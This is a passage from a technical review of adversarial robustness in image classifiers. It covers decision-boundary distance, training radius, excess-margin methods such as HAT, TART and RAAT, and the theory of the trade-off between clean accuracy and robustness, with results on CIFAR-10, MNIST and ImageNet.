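The effect of a larger training radius depends on where the boundary already is, so the boundary may not move proportionally farther out. *MMA Training* (2018) proves that adversarial training with a fixed radius ε maximises a lower bound on an image's boundary distance if ε is smaller than that distance, and an upper bound if ε is larger.

With two classes, the prediction flips when the loss reaches log 2 ≈ 0.69. If the highest loss within ε of an image is 0.4, the boundary must lie beyond ε. Training lowers the loss at that distance, so the surface where the loss equals 0.4 moves outward, and the boundary has to stay outside it. If the highest loss within ε is 2, the boundary lies inside ε, and training moves the surface where the loss equals 2. That surface is on the far side of the boundary, so it can move outward without the boundary moving.

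This may help explain why Paiton and colleagues' robust ResNet-50, trained at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, still had a boundary within 0.5 of more than a quarter of the test images. *MMA Training* replaces the fixed radius with each training image's current distance to the boundary.

The training radius doesn't limit the boundary distance either. In 2024, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attacked their ImageNet transformers with 100-step PGD at radii up to 32/255. The adversarial training had used a radius of 4/255, but robust accuracy declined smoothly as the attack radius grew, with no sudden drop just beyond 4/255. Below 12/255, even the network trained with only a gradient penalty kept a robust accuracy of around 10% or higher, about a hundred times that of random guessing.

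Training the same network at several radii and measuring each resulting network in the same way would isolate the effect of the radius. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) uses networks trained at radii of k/255 for different values of k, and defines distance along the direction that a PGD attack finds. This distance can't be shorter than the true boundary distance, but it may be longer, because PGD is designed to increase the loss rather than to find the nearest boundary.

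Another reason to measure linearity at a common radius is that the linearity error γ is a maximum over the allowed region, so it can only stay the same or increase as the region grows. On a quadratic loss, doubling the radius makes γ four times larger in the same network. If researchers measured each network at its own training radius, those trained at larger radii could look less linear just because the measurement covered a larger region.

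The existing evidence on curvature doesn't isolate the effect of the radius because the experiments differ in too many other ways. The fourfold fall in normalized curvature described earlier came from a CIFAR-100 network trained at an ℓ2 radius of 0.1, and the fall of more than three orders of magnitude came from an ImageNet transformer trained at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255. The stronger training probably contributed to the larger fall, but the dataset or the architecture could have contributed too.

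### Handwritten digits compared with photographs

Paiton and colleagues repeated their measurements on MNIST, using 500 test images that all their networks classified correctly. The table shows accuracy after perturbations of a given ℓ2 length, both along the direction in which the boundary is nearest and along the tenth direction found.

| Length of perturbation | Standard, nearest direction | Standard, tenth direction | Robust, nearest direction | Robust, tenth direction |
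|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.59% | 98.59% | 98.56% | 98.56% |
| 2 | 1.77% | 93.55% | 68.99% | 98.56% |
| 4 | 0% | 32.74% | 0.59% | 80.16% |
| 6 | 0% | 16.55% | 0% | 40.74% |

The two networks are almost equally accurate on clean images, but under a perturbation of length 2 the robust network is 68.99% accurate and the other is 1.77% accurate. Interpolating as before gives the robust network a median boundary distance of about 2.6, roughly three times the 0.84 estimated for the robust CIFAR-10 network. The ratio is even larger when each distance is spread evenly over all the pixel values, since 2.6 is then a change of about 24/255 per pixel on MNIST and 0.84 is about 4/255 per value on CIFAR-10.

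The distance to the boundary also grows much faster from one direction to the next on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. With perturbations of length 2, the standard MNIST network's accuracy rises from 1.77% in the nearest direction to 93.55% in the tenth. With perturbations of length 0.25, the standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy rises only from 1.91% to 10.48%, so its boundary is close in many more directions.

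Much of this difference could come from the limits on pixel values. MNIST pixels are mostly pure black or white, so a change can only move them toward gray. Paiton and colleagues found that most adversarial examples on MNIST lay in thin regions between the decision boundary and the edge of the valid pixel range. In the six-dimensional subspace of the standard network, the boundary was outside the valid range in 90% of sampled directions. On CIFAR-10, at least 40% of directions stayed inside the range for the standard network in every subspace tested. Their search also found fewer than 30 perpendicular directions for more than 95% of MNIST images, compared with at least 50 for every CIFAR-10 image.

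As described earlier, boundary curvature was lower overall on MNIST, although the robust MNIST boundary was the more curved one within the nearest-boundary subspaces. The lower overall curvature may only reflect the longer distances on MNIST, so it doesn't mean MNIST boundaries have a simpler shape.

### ImageNet, and images with their frequencies reversed

In 2020, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained networks against ℓ2 attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and used a pretrained robust network for ImageNet. The last column of the table shows each network's robust accuracy divided by its clean accuracy, which is the share of correctly classified images for which PGD found no boundary within the training radius.

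| Dataset and network | Pixel values | ℓ2 training radius | Same length spread evenly | Correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 784 | 2 | 18/255 per value | 77% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | 3,072 | 1 | 4.6/255 per value | 66% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 150,528 | 3 | 2.0/255 per value | 61% |

The ImageNet radius is the largest of the three in ℓ2 length but the smallest per pixel value. ImageNet also has 1,000 classes and far more varied images, so the lower survival rate may not be due to image size alone.

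Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues ran an experiment to separate the influence of the data from that of the network. They expressed each image as a mixture of cosine patterns, ordered from coarse to fine, then reversed the order to swap broad shapes with fine detail and trained new networks on the results. Standard MNIST and ImageNet networks usually have a close boundary at low frequencies and a distant one at high frequencies, and this pattern roughly reversed too. The effect was less obvious on CIFAR-10, where the distances had been more even before the reversal. So the data largely determine which directions have a nearby boundary.

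Architecture still affects how robust a network can become. Reversing the frequencies leaves the ℓ2 distance between any two images unchanged, so for every classifier of the original images there is an equally accurate and robust classifier of the reversed ones. On MNIST, adversarial training did about equally well on both versions. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was lower on the reversed images for all three architectures, falling from 50% to 36% for a VGG-19, from 52% to 37% for a ResNet-18 and from 55% to 42% for a DenseNet-121. These networks apply small filters to neighbouring pixels, which suits ordinary photographs better than reversed ones. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues did not tune the training for the reversed images, which may account for some of the gap.

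### ResNet-50 and WideResNet-70-16

Paiton and colleagues compared their ResNet-50 networks with a much larger pair, a standard and a robust WideResNet-70-16. The two standard networks had almost the same boundary distances despite differing in size and clean accuracy. The robust WideResNet had longer distances than the robust ResNet-50, as expected from its higher robust accuracy. Both differences were much smaller than the difference between standard and adversarial training. Paiton and colleagues conclude that the training method affects distance and curvature far more than the architecture does.

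This conclusion is sound for the comparison between standard and adversarial training. Paiton and colleagues also attribute the gap between the two robust networks mainly to training settings, but this is less certain because those networks came from different research groups and differed in both architecture and training recipe. The two standard networks had similar boundary distances, which shows that size makes little difference under standard training, but a large network could still gain more from adversarial training than a small one.

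Some finer details differed between the architectures. Adversarial training made the wrong classes around cat images more varied in the ResNet-50 but less varied in the WideResNet, where their entropy fell from 1.53 to 1.41. Averaged over all ten classes, entropy rose in both networks, but less in the WideResNet (from 1.59 to 1.66) than in the ResNet-50.

### Width and the local Lipschitz constant

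*Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (2020) trained 34-layer WideResNets of different widths on CIFAR-10 with TRADES. It found that wider networks (those with more units in each layer) had lower perturbation stability, the share of images for which an attack can't change the prediction, whether or not the prediction was right.

Stability, the share of predictions that an attack leaves unchanged, can fall while robust accuracy rises. Suppose a narrow network classifies 80 of 100 images correctly. Under attack, it keeps 50 of those correct answers and 12 of its 20 wrong ones, so its stability is 62% and its robust accuracy is 50%. Suppose a wider network classifies 86 correctly and keeps 52 of those answers, but only 6 of its 14 wrong ones. Its stability is 58% and its robust accuracy is 52%. Stability falls partly because the wider network has fewer wrong answers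 to keep.

The paper's explanation is that greater width raises the local Lipschitz constant, so the output can change faster as the input moves. It derives this from neural tangent kernel theory, which approximates a very wide network with a model linear in its weights. The approximation works best when the weights stay close to their starting values, so it may not describe a network after long adversarial training.

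*Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021) tested the effect of making networks smaller. Reducing the depth or width lowered the measured Lipschitz constant and improved stability, as did cutting the deeper layers. However, the paper also found that adversarial training needs a large network, so it recommends shrinking only selected layers.

A lower Lipschitz constant doesn't always mean a more distant boundary. The lower bound on distance given earlier, F(x) / Lip, stays the same if a smaller network has half the Lipschitz constant and half the score difference F(x).

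### Large transformers

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured input gradients on 10,000 ImageNet images for a ResNet-50 and the base and large Swin Transformers (Swin-B and Swin-L). Gradient norms are ℓ1, and robust accuracies are under AutoAttack at 4/255.

| Network | Gradient norm, standard | Gradient norm, robust | Clean accuracy, robust | Robust accuracy, robust | Correct answers that survive |
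|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 3,013 | 56.8 | 63.99% | 34.96% | 55% |
| Swin-B | 3,892 | 37.4 | 76.86% | 56.16% | 73% |
| Swin-L | 2,408 | 33.7 | 78.53% | 59.56% | 76% |

The robust networks' gradients are 53 to 104 times smaller than the standard networks', so adversarial training again has a far larger effect than size or architecture. Swin-L keeps a slightly larger share of its correct answers under the attack than Swin-B, and its gradient is slightly smaller. The larger transformer was therefore no less stable on the images it classified correctly, although this comparison covers only two networks.

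The ResNet-50 and the Swin networks differ in training recipe as well as architecture, and their average gradients also depend on how often each network fails under attack. In the robust Swin-B, the average gradient norm was 11.0 on images that withstood a ten-step PGD attack and 75.9 on the rest, compared with 11.8 and 86.8 in the ResNet-50. If the Swin-B had failed on as many images as the ResNet-50, its overall average would have been about 50 instead of 37.4. About two thirds of the gap between the two networks' averages therefore comes from the Swin-B failing less often, and the rest from its smaller gradients within each group.

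These transformer results cover the gradient and curvature of the loss, not the curvature of the decision boundary, which Paiton and colleagues measured only in ResNets and small MNIST networks. The results also do not carry over directly to models that classify an image by matching it to written descriptions. In these models, the boundary depends on which descriptions the user supplies, so the same image can have a different boundary distance for each list of classes.

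## Does pushing the boundary outward cost clean accuracy?

When the boundary moves away from one class, it moves into space that could hold images of another, and the network misclassifies any clean images the boundary passes. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, attribute the drop in clean accuracy to this. They examined how the boundary changes during adversarial training and concluded that the margin along certain adversarial directions grows more than robustness requires.

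### More distance than an attacker can use

An image has a separate margin along every direction. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* defines the margin along a direction v of length one as

m(x, v) = min |a| such that x + av lies on the boundary

For a linear classifier with w = (3, 4), the margin at a point where F = 1 is 0.2 along w, 0.33 along the first coordinate and infinite parallel to the boundary. If an attacker can move an image by at most 0.5, a margin of 0.6 stops the attack as well as a margin of 10 does. The extra 9.4 adds nothing to robust accuracy at that radius, but the region it covers may contain clean images of another class.

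In *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training*, Yi, Lai and Li (2026) trained small networks on a three-dimensional example that Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli designed. The two classes form noisy circles, one inside the other, at different heights. Height separates the classes perfectly, but the noise blurs the difference in radius. The last row of the table is for Yi and colleagues' method, TART, described below.

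| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100% | 56% |
| Adversarial | 92% | 77% |
| TART | 96% | 79% |

Adversarial training left the margin in the height direction unbounded, so the network had stopped using height. TART kept that margin finite.

For example, suppose the outer circle has an average radius of 1.3 and a height of 0.1, the inner circle has an average radius of 0.7 and a height of −0.1, and an attacker can move a point by 0.25. A classifier that uses only height gets every clean point right, but every point is 0.1 from the boundary, so the attacker can push any of them across. A classifier that uses only the radius r, with F = r − 1, keeps a typical outer point 0.3 from the boundary, which is farther than the attacker can move it. However, this classifier gets a clean outer point wrong if noise has moved it to r = 0.95.

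If we add a little of the height h, the function becomes F = (r − 1) + 0.6h. The noisy point now has F = −0.05 + 0.06 = 0.01, so it is classified correctly. The typical outer point has F = 0.36 and a slope of √(1 + 0.36) ≈ 1.17, so its boundary distance is 0.31, slightly more than before. Its margin in the height direction has fallen from infinity to 0.6, which is still more than twice as far as the attacker can move it. In this example, giving up excess margin improves clean accuracy without reducing robustness.

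The evidence from photographs is less direct. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) compares two versions of ReBAT, an existing adversarial training method, on CIFAR-10, one of which switches to a larger radius, such as 10/255, partway through training. At the best checkpoints, the switch lowered clean accuracy from 82.09% to 77.57% and raised accuracy under AutoAttack at the usual attack size only from 50.72% to 50.91%. The larger radius may have helped more against larger attacks.

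Moving the boundary outward does not always reduce clean accuracy. The robust MNIST network described earlier had a boundary much farther from the images than the standard network's, yet almost the same clean accuracy. Which images gain distance may matter more. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argues that standard training increases the smallest margins, which helps accuracy, but lowers the average margin, which hurts robustness. If adversarial training does the reverse, it could move the boundary farther from typical images by moving it past a few difficult ones.

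### Helper examples

Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli's remedy, helper-based adversarial training (HAT), adds training points beyond the attack radius to stop the boundary from moving too far. Suppose PGD has found a perturbation δ for an image x. As *HALO* (2025) describes the method, the helper example and its label are

x̃ = x + 2δ,  ỹ = the class that a standard model predicts at x + δ

HAT adds a loss on these pairs to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) says the helpers are meant to restrain excessive margins.

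With a radius of 8/255, x + δ differs from the image x by up to 8/255 in each pixel value, and the helper x + 2δ differs by up to 16/255. Suppose the image shows a cat and the standard model classifies x + δ as a dog. HAT trains the network to output "cat" at x + δ and "dog" at x + 2δ, so the boundary should lie between them. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli describe these helpers as wrongly labelled because the original image shows a cat.

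If the standard model still classifies x + δ as a cat, the helper example is also labelled "cat", and training on it pushes the boundary out past 16/255. This can happen because PGD attacks the network being trained, not the standard model. The method therefore limits the margin only in directions where the standard model's prediction changes.

Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli report that HAT notably improves accuracy without losing robustness. In 2022, *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* retrained HAT and competing methods on a ResNet-18, so they can be compared within one study. The CIFAR-10 results below are at 8/255.

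| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 83.50% | 57.34% | 52.69% | 47.67% |
| TRADES | 81.57% | 56.72% | 52.90% | 48.33% |
| HAT | 85.95% | 61.10% | 52.49% | 47.28% |

HAT gained 4.4 points of clean accuracy over TRADES, the method it builds on, and lost about one point under AutoAttack. Compared with ordinary adversarial training, it gained 2.5 points and lost 0.4. *Revisiting the Trade-off between Accuracy and Robustness via Weight Distribution of Filters* (2023) lists a different balance for a HAT ResNet-18, with 84.90% clean accuracy and 49.08% under AutoAttack, and lists 86.12% and 51.75% for a larger WideResNet-34-10.

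HAT may also have made the loss less linear. Its accuracy fell by 8.6 points from FGSM to PGD, compared with 4.7 points for ordinary adversarial training. A wider gap would make sense if the network has to switch classes within a short distance beyond the radius, but nobody measured the linearity error here.

### Perturbations that leave the data surface

Yi and colleagues think the loss of clean accuracy comes from perturbations that point away from the data manifold, the surface on which natural images lie. No clean images lie in those directions, so a network trained on such perturbations may distort its boundary for no benefit.

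TART needs to know which directions run along the surface. An autoencoder compresses each training image to a short list of numbers. Yi and colleagues vary these numbers one at a time, decode the results and find the main direction in which the picture changes. If these directions form the columns of a matrix A, the part of a perturbation that runs along the surface is

w = A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀδ

In each batch, TART ranks the perturbations by the length of w. It trains on the perturbed images for the upper half and on the clean originals for the lower half.

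On CIFAR-10, a WideResNet-32-10 reached 83.47% clean accuracy with TART, compared with 81.53% with ordinary adversarial training and 90.72% with standard training. TART also raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 35.89% with ordinary adversarial training to 36.58%. All these figures are low partly because the networks were trained without random crops and flips, which would have invalidated the stored surface directions. On Tiny ImageNet, TART raised clean accuracy from 49.94% to 53.19%, close to the 55.97% of standard training, while accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 25.34% to 25.11%.

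TART leaves half of each batch unperturbed, which could raise clean accuracy by itself. Yi and colleagues tested for this on artificial data, using points on a hemisphere placed in a space of 100 to 400 dimensions, so they knew exactly which surface the data lay on. They compared TART with a reversed version that perturbs the same number of images but picks those whose perturbations run least along the surface. TART had higher clean and robust accuracy in every setting. With 400 dimensions, 16 classes and a radius of 0.03, clean accuracy was 82.1% for TART and 70.5% for the reversed version.

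The choice of perturbations matters on a hemisphere, but the main CIFAR-10 comparison lacks this control, and its perturbations differ less. When Yi and colleagues attacked a standard CIFAR-10 network, the angle between the perturbation and the surface ranged from 57° to 81°. For perturbations of equal length, the part pointing off the surface is proportional to the sine of this angle, which is 0.84 at 57° and 0.99 at 81°. So even the perturbations closest to the surface pointed mostly away from it, and picking the upper half would have removed little of the supposed cause. The perturbations in TART's training may differ, because the gradients of robust networks seem to lie more along the surface.

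Yi and colleagues also prove a bound, but it doesn't help explain the gain. They show that the error rates on clean and perturbed data differ by at most four times the total variation distance between the two distributions. That distance is 1 whenever the two sets of points don't overlap. If clean images lie exactly on a thin surface, moving every image off it by any amount makes the distance 1 and the bound 4. Error rates can't differ by more than 1, so a bound of 4 gives no information, whether the step off the surface is large or small.

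### A different radius for each image

Another way to avoid excess margin is to use weaker attacks on images near the boundary. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* argues that using the same radius for every image pushes the perturbed versions of these images far into another class's region. Its method sets the radius to zero for images that a robust network misclassifies and sorts the rest into three groups by boundary distance.

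Remeasuring every distance during training would be slow, so the method uses the network's top class score as a substitute. Images with a top score of up to 2 get a radius of 5/255, those between 2 and 6 get 10/255, and those above 6 get 15/255. The method also changes the loss on perturbed images and trains the network to match, on clean images, the scores of a less robust network (trained at 6/255).

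On CIFAR-10, the resulting ResNet-18 had 85.32% clean accuracy and 48.49% accuracy under AutoAttack, 1.8 and 0.8 points higher than with ordinary adversarial training. On SVHN, clean accuracy rose from 92.47% to 93.45% and AutoAttack accuracy from 50.12% to 52.13%.

Raising the radius for the nearest group from 3/255 to 7/255 changed clean accuracy by at most 0.55 points and accuracy under 20-step PGD by about half a point. The size of the group had a larger effect. Raising its score limit from 2 to 4 put more images under the small radius and brought back the trade-off between accuracy and robustness, increasing clean accuracy from 85.32% to 87.71% but cutting accuracy under PGD from 55.58% to 52.13%.

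In 2026, Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation of 8/255 and picked out the correctly classified training images nearest the boundary, those that a perturbation of less than 0.8/255 could flip. Reducing the training perturbation for these images to 0.8/255 or to zero hardly changed robust accuracy, and a suitable small perturbation improved clean accuracy. Doing the same to all the other correctly classified images badly damaged robustness.

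The first result, which Wang and colleagues call surprising, may follow from how few images are so close to the boundary. In Paiton and colleagues' robust ResNet-50, only about 5% of correctly classified test images had a boundary within a fifth of the training radius, and Wang and colleagues' limit is a tenth. If their group is similarly small, the remaining images are nearly the whole training set, and no longer perturbing them is close to abandoning adversarial training. Also, if a perturbation of 0.8/255 can change an image's predicted class, that image is unlikely to become robust at 8/255, however it is used in training.

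Their method, RAAT, gives these images a small fixed perturbation and adds a penalty. It makes two altered copies of each training image (by cropping or flipping, for example), attacks both and blends them. The penalty is small if the prediction on the blend matches the same blend of the predictions on the two unattacked copies. Wang and colleagues prove that, for very small perturbations, the penalty depends only on second and higher derivatives, so it is close to a penalty on curvature.

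| Dataset, ResNet-18 | Training | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 82.92% | 46.74% |
| | Cons-AT | 83.42% | 47.72% |
| | RAAT | 83.69% | 47.94% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial | 56.56% | 25.02% |
| | Cons-AT | 58.53% | 25.39% |
| | RAAT | 58.53% | 25.65% |

Cons-AT is an earlier method that makes predictions on two attacked copies of an image agree, without treating images near the boundary differently. It accounts for most of RAAT's gain. The remaining differences are at most 0.27 points, about the size of the variation between training runs. On a wider network, RAAT improved AutoAttack accuracy by 0.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on CIFAR-100, but left clean accuracy almost unchanged on both.

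### Should images near the boundary count for more?

Other researchers draw the opposite lesson and focus training on images near the boundary, because these are the easiest to attack. Two such methods, GAIRAT and MAIL, give these images larger weights in the loss. *MMA Training* instead adapts the radius to each image's boundary distance, and TE treats the labels of images near the boundary as unreliable once the images are perturbed. Wang and colleagues collected published CIFAR-100 results for ResNet-18 networks trained with these methods.

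| Method | Images near the boundary | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIRAT | Larger weight | 58.43% | 17.54% |
| MAIL | Larger weight | 60.74% | 22.44% |
| MMA | Radius set by distance | 60.60% | 18.40% |
| HAT | Helpers limit the margin | 59.19% | 23.75% |
| TE | Labels treated as unreliable | 56.45% | 26.30% |

Every method except TE had higher clean accuracy and lower robustness than Wang and colleagues' own adversarially trained network (56.56% clean and 25.02% robust accuracy), regardless of how it treated images near the boundary. The training recipes differ between papers, so the table doesn't show which treatment is better. In Yi and colleagues' matched runs on CIFAR-10, GAIRAT performed almost the same as ordinary adversarial training, with 81.37% clean accuracy against 81.53%, and 36.03% under AutoAttack against 35.89%.

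The disagreement may be partly over what "near" means. An image whose boundary is at 7/255 needs only slightly more distance to survive an attack at 8/255, so giving it extra weight makes sense. An image at 0.5/255 probably can't be made robust without moving the boundary across its neighbours. Wang and colleagues lowered the perturbation only for images within 0.8/255 of the boundary and lost almost no robustness, while the moderate-margin method lost several points when it applied its small radius to more images.

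It is also unclear whether extra weight moves the boundary as intended. In *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023) question whether existing methods increase the margin of each vulnerable image during training. They propose measuring how fast the boundary moves relative to each image.

### How much accuracy comes back, and is margin the reason?

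The table below shows how much of the drop in clean accuracy each method recovers. The shares in the ResNet-18 rows are rough because they use a standard accuracy of 94.9% from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, who used a different training recipe. LBGAT, which was also retrained for the moderate-margin paper, uses a standard network's scores to guide adversarial training.

| Method and dataset | Drop in clean accuracy, in points | Recovered, in points | Share of drop recovered | Change under AutoAttack, in points |
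|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAT, CIFAR-10 | 11.4 | 2.5 | 21% | −0.4 |
| Moderate-margin, CIFAR-10 | 11.4 | 1.8 | 16% | +0.8 |
| LBGAT, CIFAR-10 | 11.4 | 1.8 | 16% | −0.4 |
| RAAT, CIFAR-10 | 12.0 | 0.8 | 6% | +1.2 |
| TART, CIFAR-10 | 9.2 | 1.9 | 21% | +0.7 |
| TART, Tiny ImageNet | 6.0 | 3.3 | 54% | −0.2 |

On CIFAR-10, at least three quarters of the drop in clean accuracy remains in every case. Either these methods remove only a small part of the excess margin, or most of the drop has another cause. Still, they recover some accuracy with almost no loss of robustness, so ordinary adversarial training probably loses some accuracy unnecessarily.

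LBGAT gets results close to HAT's without using helper examples, which suggests a different reason for the gains. In the 2022 retraining, it had 85.28% clean accuracy and 47.29% accuracy under AutoAttack. Both methods pass on information from a standard network, which is more accurate on clean images. That information could improve accuracy without reducing the margin. It could also pull the boundary back towards where the standard network has it, in which case the two explanations overlap.

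The moderate-margin paper also measured boundary distances after training, by running DeepFool on 10,000 training images. Compared with ordinary adversarial training, its network had higher clean accuracy, with fewer images close to the boundary and more far from it. This counts against the idea that a more distant boundary means lower accuracy. It doesn't refute Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli, whose claim is about certain adversarial directions, because a margin can shrink in one direction while the nearest boundary moves away. TRADES fits their hypothesis better, with the most images far from the boundary and lower clean accuracy than ordinary adversarial training.

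*Towards Understanding the Regularization of Adversarial Robustness on Neural Networks* (2020) attributes the drop to low confidence instead. It finds that adversarial training smooths the network's response in all directions, which concentrates images around the decision boundary and worsens standard performance. This is compatible with the longer distances measured in pixel space, because an image can be close to the boundary in score and far from it in pixels. If a standard network has a score difference of F = 10 and a slope of 100, a linear boundary is 0.1 away. If a robust network has F = 1 and a slope of 1, the boundary is 1 away, ten times as far, although the score difference is ten times smaller. An error of 2 in the score difference for a new image would flip the robust network's answer but not the standard one's. If errors like this cause most of the drop, reducing the margin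 in a few directions would recover little of the lost accuracy.

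## Can a classifier be smooth, robust and accurate at once?

Reducing excess margin recovers only a small part of the accuracy lost on CIFAR-10. The rest might be unavoidable if no classifier can be both robust and as accurate as a standard network. Tsipras and colleagues (2018) proved this for a data distribution they constructed. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) argues that image datasets differ crucially from that distribution, and that a smooth, robust and accurate classifier should exist for them.

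Comparisons of standard networks had also suggested a conflict between accuracy and robustness. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet classifiers and found that smaller perturbations fooled the more accurate ones. Its fitted curve puts the ℓ∞ distance to the least likely class at about 0.046 for a network with 60% accuracy and 0.016 for one with 80%. But a trend across different architectures can't show that an accurate network has to be easy to fool.

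### One reliable feature and many weak ones

In Tsipras and colleagues' distribution, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the other d features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is wrong only when the noise exceeds three standard deviations. A classifier that uses this average is 99.9% accurate, while one that uses x₁ alone is 95% accurate.

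Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.06. Shifting all the weak features towards the wrong class moves their average from 0.03y to −0.03y and reduces the averaging classifier's accuracy to 0.1%. The same attack can't change the sign of x₁, which is +1 or −1, so the other classifier's accuracy stays at 95%.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can do well on both measures. If its clean error is at most δ and the attack radius is at least 2η, its robust accuracy is at most

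pδ / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, this bound is 19δ, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%.

The proof works because the attack gives the weak features exactly the distribution they have in the opposite class, so no classifier can detect the shift. On clean data, x₁ points to the wrong class in 5% of cases, while the weak features as a group point to the right one. A classifier with a total error of 1% can follow x₁ in at most a fifth of these cases. Under attack, x₁ is right and the weak features as a group are wrong for 95% of inputs. The classifier still follows x₁ at most a fifth of the time, so it classifies at most 0.95 × 0.2 = 19% of all inputs correctly this way. In the remaining 5%, all the features point to the wrong class, and a classifier that predicted the opposite of what they all indicate would lose far more accuracy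 on clean data.

More training data would not help, because the conflict lies in the distribution itself.

A robust linear classifier has to ignore the weak features. A weak feature with weight w adds 0.03w to the correct class's score on average, and the attack subtracts 0.06w. The noise cancels over 10,000 features, but the attacker's shifts all point the same way and add up. Tsipras and colleagues proved that adversarial training sets the weak features' weights to zero in a soft-margin support vector machine, a common type of linear classifier. The classifier then has 95% accuracy on both clean and attacked inputs.

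Linear classifiers trained to tell the digits 5 and 7 apart behaved similarly. The standard classifier gave weight even to pixels only weakly correlated with the label, while the robust one ignored them. Standard training on the strongly correlated pixels alone also produced a robust classifier. Adding more pixels raised accuracy but lowered robustness.

On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell as the training radius grew, from 92.20% for a standard network to 89.64% at 2/255, 86.54% at 4/255 and 79.57% at 8/255. Using unperturbed images for half of each batch at 8/255 raised clean accuracy to 84.72% but lowered robust accuracy from 41.93% to 37.56%. These results are consistent with the theorem, but also with almost any explanation in which a larger radius lowers clean accuracy more.

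### Classes in image datasets are far apart

Yang and colleagues measured how close images from different classes come to each other in the ℓ∞ norm. Restricted ImageNet, which Tsipras and colleagues used, is a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes.

| Dataset | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | Usual attack radius |
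|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

Any two CIFAR-10 training images from different classes differ by at least 0.212, or 54/255, in some pixel value, so an attacker who can change each pixel value by up to 0.031 can't make them identical, even by altering both. The SVHN and Restricted ImageNet figures leave out a few duplicated or very noisy images.

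Separation of this kind guarantees that a smooth, accurate and robust classifier exists. Suppose every point of class A is at least 2r from every point of class B. Define

f(x) = ( dist(x, B) − dist(x, A) ) / 2r

where dist is the distance to the nearest point of a class, and predict A when f is positive.

1. Moving x by t changes each of the two distances by at most t, so f changes by at most t/r. Its Lipschitz constant is therefore at most 1/r.
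2. At any point of A, dist(x, A) is zero and dist(x, B) is at least 2r, so f is at least 1.
3. A perturbation shorter than r lowers f by less than 1, so f stays positive and the prediction stays correct. The same argument works for class B with the signs reversed.

With 2r = 0.212, an image from A that is attacked with a perturbation of 0.031 stays within 0.031 of A and at least 0.181 from B, so f is still at least 0.71. With more than two classes, the classifier computes the distance to each class and picks the nearest class.

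This argument doesn't apply to Tsipras and colleagues' distribution, because points from opposite classes can lie arbitrarily close together. Its normally distributed features can take any value, and x₁ doesn't always match the label.

### Poor generalization as an explanation

If such classifiers exist, training must be failing to find them. To see how, Yang and colleagues trained networks with several methods and estimated the local Lipschitz constant on test images. They used ten gradient steps to search for the largest value of ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₁ / ‖x − x′‖∞ within the attack radius, so the estimates are lower bounds. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results, with robust accuracy measured under ten-step PGD at radius 0.031. The TRADES row uses the heaviest of the three penalties they tried.

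| Training | Local Lipschitz constant | Clean accuracy, training images | Clean accuracy, test images | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 426 | 100.00% | 93.81% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradient penalty | 29 | 94.90% | 80.74% | 25.26% | 21.32% |
| Adversarial | 26 | 99.84% | 83.51% | 93.45% | 43.51% |
| TRADES | 13 | 98.93% | 84.46% | 91.23% | 48.58% |

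On its training images, the adversarially trained network is smooth, robust and almost perfectly accurate. Its clean accuracy is 10.3 points below the standard network's on test images but only 0.16 points below on training images. Yang and colleagues conclude that current robust training methods generalize poorly, and that the conflict between robustness and accuracy is not inherent.

Smoothness alone does not make a network robust, though. The network trained with a gradient penalty has nearly the same Lipschitz constant as the adversarially trained one, but only half the robust accuracy. Boundary distance also depends on the score difference, which may be smaller in the network trained with a gradient penalty.

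Poor generalization explains less of the accuracy loss on other datasets. On Restricted ImageNet, the same TRADES penalty lowered test accuracy by 4.6 points and training accuracy by 4.4 points compared with standard training, so nearly all of the drop also appeared on the training images. A small MNIST network trained the same way had 97.5% clean accuracy on both training and test images, compared with 99.2% on test images after standard training. A larger network lost no accuracy under this penalty, so the small one probably lacked the capacity to be both robust and accurate.

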